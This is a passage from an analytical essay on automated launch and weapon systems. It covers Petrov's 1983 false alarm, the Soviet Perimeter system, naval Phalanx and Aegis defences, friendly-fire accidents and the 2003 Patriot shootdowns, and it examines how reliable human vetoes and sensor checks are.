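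Petrov said he judged the alarm false because he thought a surprise attack unlikely even in a tense year, knew the new system was unreliable, and did not believe the United States would attack with so few missiles. Forden quotes him as saying, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." RFE/RL adds that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Radar was a valuable check because sunlight on a cloud cannot produce a radar echo, but ground radars detect a missile only after it has risen above their horizon, so the lack of confirmation in the first minutes proved little. The argument about numbers also depended on luck because, as Forden points out, the reflection might have looked like hundreds of launches, and the same reasoning would then have supported the alarm.

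PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) is much more sceptical of Petrov's story. In some interviews he said he was forbidden to use what the picture operators told him, and in others he said their report helped him decide. The article relies heavily on a retired general, Vasily Lata, who says the satellites were still being tested and had no part in controlling nuclear forces. Podvig, however, dates the system's formal acceptance to December 1982. Podvig also believes that the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, which contradicts Forden's statement that Petrov refused to pass it on.

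Podvig concludes that the danger of the incident is somewhat exaggerated. He argues that the General Staff would at most have sent a "preliminary command", which connects the launch circuits but does not order a launch, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. His argument depends on Soviet policy, which the sources disagree about. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes launching on warning as the main Soviet option. Even so, no evidence has emerged that anyone above Petrov was preparing to act on the alarm.

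### What Perimeter needed before it could launch

The Soviet Union built Perimeter because waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating carried a risk that the first ones might kill the people who were waiting. The system used command rockets, which would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes and broadcast the launch order by radio directly to the silos. On 13 November 1984 a missile took off from Kapustin Yar, and about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites monitored the launch, which seemed unexceptional, according to *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009). Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to a West Hawaii Today (2012) article about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on the system.

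The 2001 chapter lists three conditions for retaliation without an order from the leadership at the time:

- The supreme commander has authorised it in advance.
- The control system's equipment confirms that it has lost contact with him.
- Sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory.

Podvig's later paper gives nearly the same list and adds that the General Staff's central command post must also be lost. The preliminary command serves as the advance authorisation. Until someone sends it, he writes, the forces are physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. The command is therefore an interlock as well as a way to activate the system, so the sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm could not have launched anything by itself.

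Accounts of the sensors differ. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer who says he and his subordinates designed the trigger, listed seismic, light and radiation sensors. A 2009 *Wired* article, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, lists seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. Nobody has published a reliable account of how many kinds of sensor had to detect an attack.

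### Automatic launch or a crew in a bunker

The three conditions leave open whether a person had to approve the launch once they were met. Perimeter's informal name, "Dead Hand", suggests that nobody did, and the American analyst Bruce Blair wrote that the system could launch virtually the entire Russian missile force "without human intervention". In a discussion below his online note *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig replies that Blair had confused launching without any action by the missiles' local crews, which was possible, with launching without a human order. A person would still have given the order that the command rockets carried.

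Soviet planners considered full automation. Under one plan, described in the 2001 chapter, leaders who received the first signs of an attack could activate Perimeter, and the system would launch the command rockets unless they sent a stop order within a set time. Sending that order required a working communication link. The planners rejected the idea because they might be unable to stop the process once it had begun.

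Surikov told an American interviewer in 1993 that two senior officials approved his automatic trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and it "was never realized". *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) presents his account as a summary based on notes rather than a transcript, and warns that many Soviet interviewees were uncomfortable with the questions. Still, Surikov was describing the defeat of his own project, so he had little obvious reason to invent it. According to the blogger Rijmenants (2010), Vitalii Kataev, another official in the same collection, described Dead Hand as one of two triggers for the command rockets. The two statements are compatible if Kataev was describing a design that was never realized.

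The best single piece of evidence is a Central Committee document from 1985. Its author, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". He is unlikely to have written that if such a system had just entered service. The document does not rule out a later change, but it was written at the time and does not rely on anyone's memory.

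In other accounts, a crew carried out the last step. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the period, told Daily Kos (2009) that three or four duty officers would sit in a buried concrete globe and work through a checklist of three conditions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the *Wired* article as giving the authority to one man in a hidden bunker. These accounts are not fully independent, because Podvig helped Hoffman prepare material for his book, and both Podvig's paper and the 2001 chapter draw on Yarynich's writings. According to the chapter's notes, there is "almost no information" about the Russian command system. There is fairly good evidence that Perimeter did not launch by itself in 1985, but weaker evidence about who sat in the bunker and how much choice they had. Podvig says the crew's degree of autonomy is unknown.

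### Why several sensors can be wrong together

An automatic version of Perimeter would have depended entirely on its launch conditions. The argument for trusting them is that one sensor may fail, but several different sensors will almost never fail at once. General Vladimir Dvorkin told PBS that the control system had so many levels and links that nobody could tamper with it. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Both statements concern people who launch without permission and do not cover a system that follows its approved rule after wrongly detecting an attack.

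Suppose each of four sensors gives a false reading on one day in 1,000 (an invented figure). If the errors are independent, all four are wrong on the same day with probability (1/1,000)^4, or one in a trillion. Now suppose that an event which affects all four sensors happens on one day in a million. If q is the chance of that event, p the chance of a separate error and n the number of sensors, then:

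P(all wrong) = q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

The result is about one in a million, a million times the first answer. A fifth sensor would make almost no difference if the same event affected it too.

The table is a rough assessment of which events could satisfy the reported conditions, assuming each event is large and close enough for the sensors to register it.

| Event | Seismic shock | Flash | Pressure wave | Radiation | Lost contact |
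|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong earthquake | Yes | No | Weak | No | Possible |
| Large meteor exploding in the air | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Possible |
| Ammunition depot explosion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Possible |
| Reactor accident | Weak | Weak | Weak | Yes | Unlikely |
| One accidental nuclear explosion in the capital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely |

Radiation distinguishes a nuclear explosion from a meteor or a burning depot. Those events would not meet a rule that requires radiation, but they would meet one that accepts any two kinds of signal. No combination of these sensors would rule out an accidental nuclear explosion, because every reading would be correct. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single detonation, presumably because they would consider it an accident, but if the detonation had killed them, no leader would have been left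 to make that choice.

An error in a computer that several sensors share can also cause a false warning. On 9 November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into the American warning computer, and three command posts saw the same false display of a massive Soviet attack. Officers cancelled the alert within minutes after checking the original satellite data and the radars, neither of which showed any missiles. The separate sensors helped greatly, but only because people checked them instead of trusting the combined display. The Soviet Union had a similar false alarm in January 1978, when a radar commander ran his computer in training mode for a visiting party official and sent a false warning of a Chinese attack to every higher command centre.

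### Why silence proves little

Communications fail for many ordinary reasons. Fishing trawlers cut the American warning system's submarine cables, and Thule's second main link did not open until September 1961. In 2003 a Patriot missile unit operated without a connection to its network, although no enemy had destroyed its headquarters. Silence from a headquarters is therefore poor evidence that it has been destroyed, though a reply is good evidence that it survives. IFF has the same limitation.

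Suppose that in any given hour of a crisis, there is a one in 10,000 chance that an enemy destroys headquarters and a one in 100 chance that an ordinary fault cuts off its communications. If contact is lost, the chance that headquarters has been destroyed is only about 1%. Backup channels that reduce ordinary failures to one in 10,000 would raise that chance to 50%, but half of all losses of contact would still be false alarms.

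Requiring sensors to detect nuclear explosions, as well as silence from headquarters, does not solve the problem, because explosions can cut communications without killing anyone there. Suppose the sensors have detected explosions, headquarters has a 50% chance of having survived, and a surviving headquarters would have a 50% chance of being out of contact. Silence then raises the chance that headquarters is gone from 50% to only 67%. Its leaders may be alive and may have decided against retaliation, but be unable to tell anyone.

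The *Wired* account quoted in HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System* describes a partial safeguard. If the line to the General Staff still worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down. But the safeguard depends on that line, so it would be unavailable if the line had failed for some reason other than an attack.

A duty crew could still refuse to launch, and there is some evidence that Soviet officers would question an order that made no sense. Podvig reports that in the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one division obeyed, and the rest recognised the mistake. Perimeter's crew would have had less information to judge by than Petrov, who could ask what the picture operators saw and reason that a country starting a nuclear war would launch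 more than five missiles. Officers in the bunker would have received their authorisation during a crisis in which an attack seemed likely, with no working line to anyone who could tell them of a mistake.

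## Ship defences that fire by themselves, 1980–1996

In 1980, the US Navy began fitting its ships with Phalanx, a gun that could fire without an order. It was the last line of defence against anti-ship missiles. The aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* received the first full installation that year.

### Less than a minute

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar for as long as possible. In average weather, the radar can first detect it at a distance of roughly

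d = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water can therefore detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27.5 kilometres away. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a training text for the sailors who operate American fire-control equipment, describes some missiles that fly at nine-tenths of the speed of sound and others that fly at more than twice the speed of sound. From 27.5 kilometres, the slower kind arrives in about 90 seconds and the faster kind in 40 or less.

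The crew cannot use all of that time, because the radar needs several echoes to form a track and the ship has to destroy the missile far enough away to avoid the wreckage. According to the training text, the time from first detection to engagement is less than a minute. If a radar operator, an identification officer, the captain and a weapons operator each took ten seconds in turn, a missile at twice the speed of sound would hit the ship as the last of them finished.

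On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter launched two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark*, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors. The crew expected no attack and had left Phalanx, the ship's automatic gun, in standby. The captain said that he had no time to fire and that the ship's defences were in order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He later joined the sailors' families in a lawsuit that blamed the deaths on a defective Phalanx design. The courts never decided whether the design was defective, because a trial could have exposed military secrets (Los Angeles Times, 1993). A gun in standby would not have fired however good its design was, so the attack is poor evidence about Phalanx's reliability. It is better evidence of the harm a missed attack can do, which here far exceeded the two deaths in the Phalanx accidents described below.

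### How Phalanx decides

Phalanx combines a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, two radar antennas and a computer on one mounting. The search antenna finds objects and gives the computer their bearing, range, speed, heading and altitude. The computer discards anything moving away from the ship. It then checks whether each remaining object could hit the ship, on its present course or after a turn, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum. Operators can adjust these two limits within a fixed range.

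If the object passes these tests, the mounting turns towards it and the second antenna, which covers a much smaller area more precisely, starts to track it. The computer waits until it estimates that the chance of a hit is highest. It then fires the gun if the system is in automatic mode, or recommends firing if the system is in semi-automatic mode. During the burst, the radar tracks both the outgoing rounds and the target, and the computer corrects the aim to bring the rounds onto the target.

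Phalanx selects targets only by how they move and, unlike the invented gun at the start, does not use IFF. A friendly jet that flies towards the ship at a suitable speed therefore matches the target profile as well as a missile does. The mounting needs little from the ship except electricity and cooling water, so it can work on a damaged warship or on a supply ship with few sensors. But this independence also means that the gun fires without information that people elsewhere on board may have, such as which friendly aircraft are due back.

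The Ship Self-Defense System later addressed part of this problem by connecting a ship's radars, IFF equipment, missiles and decoys through a shared network and automating the steps from detection to engagement. According to the training text, it coordinates the sensors and weapons but is not meant to improve any of them individually. The network can therefore supply a missing IFF reply, but it cannot correct a radar that measures an object's course wrongly.

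### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis is a much larger system, developed in the 1970s to defend ships against aircraft, missiles, surface vessels and submarines. Its main radar, SPY, can track more than 100 objects at once. The crew controls the system's automatic functions with "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules entered at a console. According to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper written at the US Naval War College, these rules can refer to an object's position, course, speed, identity and IFF response, and to whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water.

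The following statements are invented, as are their numbers:

- If an object in the air is below 100 metres and closing faster than 250 metres per second, label it a suspected missile.
- If a suspected missile comes within 20 kilometres, select a weapon for it.
- If the system has selected a weapon and is in automatic mode, fire.

The crew controls how far the system proceeds on its own by choosing which of the three statements to activate. If only the labelling rule is active, the system helps people notice a threat, but if all three are active, it goes from a radar echo to a launch unless someone stops it.

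Now suppose that intelligence officers warn of a missile battery on an island to the north, and the crew adds a rule that labels any airborne object coming from the island a suspected missile. A rescue helicopter takes off from the island at 60 metres per second. It is too slow to meet the original labelling rule, but the new rule labels it a suspected missile, so the system selects a weapon once the helicopter comes within 20 kilometres. Each rule looks reasonable by itself. The person who wrote the weapon-selection rule was thinking of fast, low objects, and the person who wrote the island rule may have wanted only to draw attention to whatever came from there.

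Montgomery found that operators distrusted Aegis partly because they did not understand how the statements interact. They also doubted the radar. She bases this finding of distrust on an interview with one officer, a former air-defence instructor, so it is weak evidence about the whole fleet. Operators also said they kept Aegis semi-automatic because they thought a human, normally the commanding officer, should decide to use lethal force.

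The US Navy puts a deliberate human step before firing, which crews write into the doctrine statements. A key-operated interlock, the Fire Inhibit Switch, can also disable the missile launchers, even if someone has written a bad rule. Crews write the statements before a deployment, based on the threats they expect to meet. They should revise them when the ship moves to another region, where the old rules may no longer suit the surroundings, but this depends on someone remembering to do it.

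Montgomery thinks that requiring human permission to fire has become dangerous. Her paper opens with an imagined attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The captain has set Aegis to wait for permission, and supersonic missiles hit the ship seconds after the alarm. An invented attack can't show how often waiting would lose a ship, but this one is consistent with the warning times calculated from the radar horizon. The *Stark*'s captain also said that the missiles hit before he had time to fire.

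### What the radar sees near a coast

A doctrine statement can be no more reliable than the radar measurements it uses, and these depend on the air and water around the ship. Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* describes 20 live-fire exercises in which engineers recorded how far away a target was when the SPY radar established a firm track. That distance varied with conditions by as much as a factor of three or four. If a missile flies at 300 metres per second, a firm track at 30 kilometres leaves 100 seconds before impact, while one at 10 kilometres leaves 33. A crew could therefore have much less time to question the system's decision in some conditions than in others, even with the same missile and the same rules.

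Changes in air temperature and humidity bend radar waves. Sometimes they create a duct, a layer that traps the waves near the surface and carries them over the horizon. A ship can then detect a sea-skimming missile many tens of miles further away than the formula above predicts. The same conditions can leave gaps in which the radar detects nothing. They can also bring back sea clutter, the echoes from ocean waves, from hundreds of miles away. Bending can also make an object appear to change direction, so any rule based on whether an object is heading for the ship could misclassify a passing aircraft as an attacker.

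The problem is worse near coastlines, where land returns strong echoes and radar waves bend far more than they do over the open ocean. Aegis has software that filters out clutter, but Filipoff notes that complicated reflections can defeat it. According to Montgomery, a turbulent atmosphere and a cluttered coast can cause a radar to register contacts that do not exist and miss others that do. Raising a speed threshold might exclude some phantom contacts, but it would not reveal a missile hidden in the clutter.

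After missile attacks on US Navy ships in the Red Sea in 2016, the centre that develops the Navy's surface tactics named the effect of the coastal environment on combat systems as the first and perhaps most significant lesson. Until then, its best understanding of this effect had come from computer simulations and from exercises off Virginia and Southern California, where conditions are less difficult. It then updated the radar and weapon doctrines.

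Filipoff argues that the surprise was avoidable. By 2001 Johns Hopkins engineers had tested a system that measured the air around a ship with small instrument rockets and helicopters. Crews reviewed it enthusiastically, but Filipoff found hardly any trace of it in the operating fleet. He also describes a cruiser captain, Jim Kilby, who found no useful standard for tracking his radar's condition and so created one. A crew that measures neither the air nor its own radar has no good way to tell when the assumptions behind its doctrine statements no longer hold.

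### Phalanx accidents

Phalanx can cause a death even when it works as intended. On 10 February 1983, the frigate *Antrim* fired its Phalanx gun at a target drone during an exercise and hit it at close range. The wreckage bounced off the sea, hit the frigate and started a fire that badly damaged the ship. A civilian instructor on board died. The drone was the intended target, so the accident did not involve a false match or misidentification.

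On 11 October 1989, during an exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia, the amphibious cargo ship *El Paso* fired its Phalanx gun at a drone. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell because the wreck still met the criteria for a threat. Rounds hit the bridge of the assault ship *Iwo Jima*, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor. The second firing implies that the gun was in automatic mode, although public accounts do not specify the setting.

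The gun fired its second burst in response to a false match, since the wrecked drone was no longer a threat. Once the gun started firing, only *El Paso*'s crew could have stopped it. An object dropped from 100 metres reaches the sea in about four and a half seconds, so a person would have had to see that the drone was disabled and press a button in roughly the same time as the invented gun's veto window. The exercise's planners had much more time. They could have kept *Iwo Jima* out of the line of fire or set a no-fire sector, an arc in which the gun cannot shoot. Either measure would have protected the people on the bridge even if the gun had still mistaken the wreck for a threat.

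The clearest case of an automatic ship defence firing at the wrong target occurred on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. An Iraqi battery fired two Silkworm missiles towards the battleship *Missouri*, which launched chaff, clouds of reflective material that give an incoming missile a false radar target. A few miles away, the frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun locked onto the chaff and fired, and four rounds struck *Missouri*. Nobody was hurt. The British destroyer *Gloucester* fired missiles to defend the ships.

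Chaff works because a missile's radar cannot distinguish it from a ship, and here a friendly gun also treated it as a target. It is unclear from the accounts how a drifting cloud passed Phalanx's speed test, though the gun may have locked on while the chaff was still flying from its launcher. *Jarrett*'s crew could in principle have stopped the burst, but they would have had to recognise a friendly decoy within seconds while real missiles were in the air. *Missouri*'s crew knew the cloud was chaff but had no control over *Jarrett*'s gun.

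On 4 June 1996 an American A-6 Intruder was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri*, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The ship's crew was supposed to identify the jet, then find and shoot the target behind it. Instead, the ship's Phalanx gun shot down the jet. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from *Yugiri* picked them up within minutes. One needed surgery for cuts to his face, and the other had only grazes. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that a mechanical fault was blamed at first, but investigators later found human error. The gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the jet was outside the area the gun could engage.

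The jet met Phalanx's criteria as well as the target did, so the accident was partly caused by the gun matching the wrong object. But an officer had released the gun to fire, and investigators reasonably treated his early order as the decisive mistake. He could have prevented the accident by waiting, but officials disagreed about the length of the tow cable, which determined how long he needed to wait. American officials said the target trailed about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said 100 metres. At the jet's speed of 340 knots (175 metres per second), the target would have been about 25 seconds behind on the longer cable and little more than half a second behind on the shorter one. If the gap was half a second, no officer could have timed the order safely, and much of the blame would belong to whoever planned the exercise.

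In another accident, on 5 May 1994, the cruiser *Lake Erie*'s Phalanx fired two rounds while the ship was berthed at Pearl Harbor. Sailors were testing the firing circuit, and earlier inspections had missed live rounds in the ammunition drive. The test bypassed the engagement criteria, so the gun fired without a match, and better criteria would not have prevented the accident. The two rounds probably landed in undeveloped hills, and the Navy received no reports of injury.

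*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the risks of such weapons come from design rather than from operators, since the conditions for useful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. These cases partly support that argument. Phalanx's lack of IFF was a design choice, and later versions gained cameras that let an operator look at the object before firing. But *Iwo Jima* could have been kept out of the line of fire, and the firing order aboard *Yugiri* delayed, without redesigning the gun.

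### People with correct data

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers authorised the launch of two missiles, so this was not a case of Aegis firing automatically under a doctrine statement.

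A US Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared what the crew had said with what Aegis had recorded. Aegis had correctly registered that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but people in the ship's combat information centre reported that it was descending towards them. They also associated it with a military IFF code, which may have come from another aircraft at the airfield the airliner had left. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how people read their displays.

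About seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch, far longer than the few seconds an operator has to stop Phalanx, but the crew of *Vincennes* still did not correct their mistake. More time helps only if people use it to look at the evidence again. Later reports seemed to confirm the first identification, even though the correct readings were still on the screens.

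Whether an automatic system would have spared the airliner depends on its firing rule. A rule written for low, fast missiles would have rejected Flight 655, which was high and climbing. But a crew that feared an air attack might have written a different rule, such as one that matched any approaching aircraft from that airfield that did not answer warnings. Flight 655 would have matched that rule, and the system would have fired despite reading the altitude correctly, because the rule did not include altitude.

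*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines the *Vincennes* shootdown as one of four air-defence failures and compares the automatic functions of 28 systems. Bode and Watts argue that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, which leaves them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They want international law to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets, know the situation around them, and can question the system's decisions. Montgomery agrees that a person at the end of the process is an unreliable safeguard, but she wants militaries to build enough trust in the machine to let it act when time is short.

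People probably cannot meet those conditions in the minute before a sea-skimming missile arrives, so Montgomery's position is the stronger one in that case. The crew of *Vincennes* had minutes and accurate information, so a habit of rechecking the altitude could have saved the airliner without putting the ship in much more danger. A rule about human control strict enough to protect the airliner would be too strict for defence against the missile, so the two situations need different rules.

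### The missile crew woken on the Saratoga

Just after midnight on 2 October 1992, the American aircraft carrier *Saratoga* fired two Sea Sparrow missiles at the Turkish destroyer *Muavenet* during a NATO exercise in the Mediterranean. *Muavenet*, about three miles away, was playing an enemy ship. An officer in *Saratoga*'s combat direction centre, the room from which officers run the ship's weapons, had started a simulated missile attack at short notice. Nobody made sure the missile operators knew it was a simulation.

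The US Navy's Naval Safety Command gives the following sequence in a summary that draws on the Court of Inquiry.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Just after 23:30 | A supervisor wakes two missile operators who sleep in their workspace at the launcher. |
| About 23:38 | After a second, more urgent call, he wakes two more operators for the combat direction centre. |
| 23:45 | One of them reaches the targeting console but has no headset. |
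| 23:52 | With a headset, he passes three ships to the launcher crew as targets. |
| 23:54 | He relays permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. |
| 00:00 | The launcher crew assigns seven missiles. |
| About 00:03 | The tactical action officer gives the order that the crew takes as permission to fire. |
| 00:04:41 | The first missile leaves, and the second follows two seconds later. |

The missiles hit *Muavenet*'s bridge 17 seconds after launch, killing five people, including the commanding officer, and seriously injuring 13. When the console operator reported the launch, the tactical action officer replied, "What do you mean, birds away?!" He had believed throughout that everyone was taking part in an exercise.

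People fired those missiles. The equipment followed their commands, the radar tracked a real ship, and no automatic rule chose the target. A sailor pressed a button after a series of orders from other sailors and officers. The Court of Inquiry found that he had made no operating error. He had no independent way to tell a friendly ship from a hostile one, and his communication line reached only the console operator. The summary describes him as a "trigger" that others directed. Like an operator who sees only the gun's own display, he added a human action to the process but no new information.

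A misunderstanding of the words "arm and tune" contributed heavily to the accident. The missile operators had learned that officers used them only before a real firing. The two officers who approved the request did not know this and seem to have regarded it as part of the drill. One of the men at the launcher asked whether this was "the real thing", and the console operator said it was. He had about a quarter of an hour to check with the officers, who were in the same room, but never did.

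A full-time watch at the targeting console would probably have prevented this, since its operator would have heard the exercise develop. Higher commands and *Saratoga*'s own battle orders called for that watch, but the separate doctrine for its combat direction centre did not. The operator who arrived at 23:45 was also not properly briefed. Important knowledge can be lost when operators change, even when everybody is awake. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift on the cruiser *Gettysburg* in 2024 did not know of an IFF fault.

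The Court recommended permanent watches on the self-defence weapons, standard phrases, repeating orders back, and a checklist for exercises without live firing. It also recommended equipment that would let the senior officers in the combat direction centre cancel an engagement. On *Saratoga* those officers thought no missile would launch, so the equipment might not have helped unless someone had told them clearly that a launch was imminent. The checklist was more promising because it would have required the crew to make the launcher safe before the drill.

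### Waking up and the veto window

The summary describes the two men at the launcher as "a bit groggy" when they woke, but the Court did not list this among the causes. One of the men had at first correctly supposed that the event was an exercise, and he changed his mind only when he heard urgent voices, real firing terms and jets preparing to take off. A fully alert person might have reached the same wrong conclusion from that evidence, which is a good reason to be cautious about blaming grogginess.

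Still, people think less well just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. For *The effects of sleep inertia on decision-making performance* (1999), Bruck and Pisani woke volunteers abruptly at night and gave them a decision task. Performance fell to as little as 51% of its normal level in the first three minutes and could still be 20% below normal after half an hour. In *Effects of Sleep Inertia on Cognition* (2006), a small study by Wertz and colleagues, people did sums worse immediately after a full night's sleep than after staying awake all night. A shipboard alarm differs from a laboratory task, and fear or urgency may wake people faster, but the loss is large enough to matter.

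On *Saratoga*, the console operator had been awake for at most about 16 minutes when he said that the attack was real. The men at the launcher had been awake for about 34 minutes when the missiles launched. The most important exchange therefore took place while some impairment was likely, and the firing came near the end of the half hour that Bruck and Pisani measured. Sleep inertia is a plausible contributor, but the operators might have behaved the same way after an hour awake.

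The comparison is much less favourable for an automatic gun. The worst three minutes of sleep inertia last 36 times as long as the hypothetical gun's five-second veto window, and half an hour lasts 360 times as long. An operator woken by the alarm would have to make the whole decision while most impaired, if he or she could reach the controls at all. On *Saratoga*, about seven minutes passed between the second telephone call and someone sitting down at the targeting console. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers 126 kilometres in seven minutes.

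Suppose instead that the operator sleeps beside the controls and wakes in time to act. In the earlier example, an alert operator stopped nine false matches in ten, which kept the monthly chance of a wrongful firing to 1.8%. If sleep inertia cut the share of false matches stopped to 51% of the alert operator's rate, the chance would rise to about 9%, compared with 16.5% when nobody intervenes. This estimate is probably optimistic, since performance on a task that allows minutes for thought is a poor guide to a decision that must be made in five seconds.

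A crew can avoid most of the problem by waking the next operator at least half an hour before the watch begins and using part of that time for a briefing. The outgoing operator can explain the settings, which friendly aircraft to expect and any equipment faults before leaving the console. Attention also fades during a long, quiet watch, so the crew has to change operators often enough that the one on duty is still alert when the alarm sounds.

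## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews shot down two friendly aircraft with Patriot, a land-based air-defence missile system. Two British airmen died in a Tornado on 23 March, and an American pilot died in an F/A-18 on 2 April. Both times, the operators on duty believed that an enemy missile was coming.

### How Patriot classifies tracks

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station typically staffed by three operators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Patriot began as a defence against aircraft, and from 1988 the Army upgraded it to stop short-range ballistic missiles as well.

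The computer sorts tracks into classes, largely by how the objects fly. The two classes that matter here are tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range rockets that climb and then fall steeply towards their targets, and anti-radiation missiles, which are launched from aircraft and home in on a radar's transmissions. A Patriot crew that sees an anti-radiation missile approaching therefore has good reason to think it is under attack. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry into the first accident, says that Patriot identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply.

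As with the invented ship's gun, Patriot's crew had to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode but could only veto it in automatic mode. In either mode, an operator could also abort a missile in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes these controls. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's computer ran the battle once a person had given permission, which made sense for a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are harder to tell apart. The automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

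When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, because engagements with Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for a person to direct step by step. Hawley writes that the apparent success made the Army complacent, although crews had reported some near misses with friendly aircraft. The military and the manufacturer, Raytheon, had claimed success rates of up to 80%, but congressional auditors later found that Patriot had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

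### The Tornado, 23 March

In 2003, Patriot units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no role against aircraft, but their crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. This restriction did not protect friendly pilots, because both aircraft that Patriot destroyed matched the profiles of missiles that crews were allowed to engage.

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence gives an exact time only for the missile's impact. The table below sets the aircraft's actions beside the battery's, an arrangement taken from McCarthy's (2013) Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*.

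| Stage | Tornado | Patriot battery |
|---|---|---|
| Before take-off | Ground crew test the encrypted IFF and find it working | Crew watch for Iraqi ballistic missiles |
| Return to Kuwait | Crew note that the IFF switches are set correctly | Radar detects the aircraft |
| Start of descent | Pilot begins to descend towards the base | Computer classifies the track as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery |
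| The next minute or so | IFF sends no reply | Crew have about a minute to decide, and launch |
| 02:48 local time | Missile hits the aircraft at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres) | |

In Universal Time the impact came at 23:48 on 22 March, which is why many accounts give that date.

The British inquiry blamed the classification on engagement criteria that were too broad. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A profile that covers many weapons must include the full range of their behaviour. For example, if one missile approached at 600 to 900 metres per second and another at 200 to 300 (invented figures), a profile that covered both would also cover many jets, even if the enemy had only the faster missile.

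Accounts of the descent differ. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American group that supports missile defence, says it was much steeper than a normal landing and that the track would have hit the radar within seconds. The Ministry of Defence reports that the pilot had only just begun to descend and followed the published speeds and heights, and that the battery's crew had about a minute. The inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, so its version is more reliable. It also makes the accident more worrying, because it means an ordinary approach could match the profile.

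The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Unlike an anti-radiation missile, an aircraft approaching a runway eventually turns or levels off. But waiting would have been riskier against a real missile, and the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms.

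The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. Like the operator in the earlier example who has only the gun's own display, they could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

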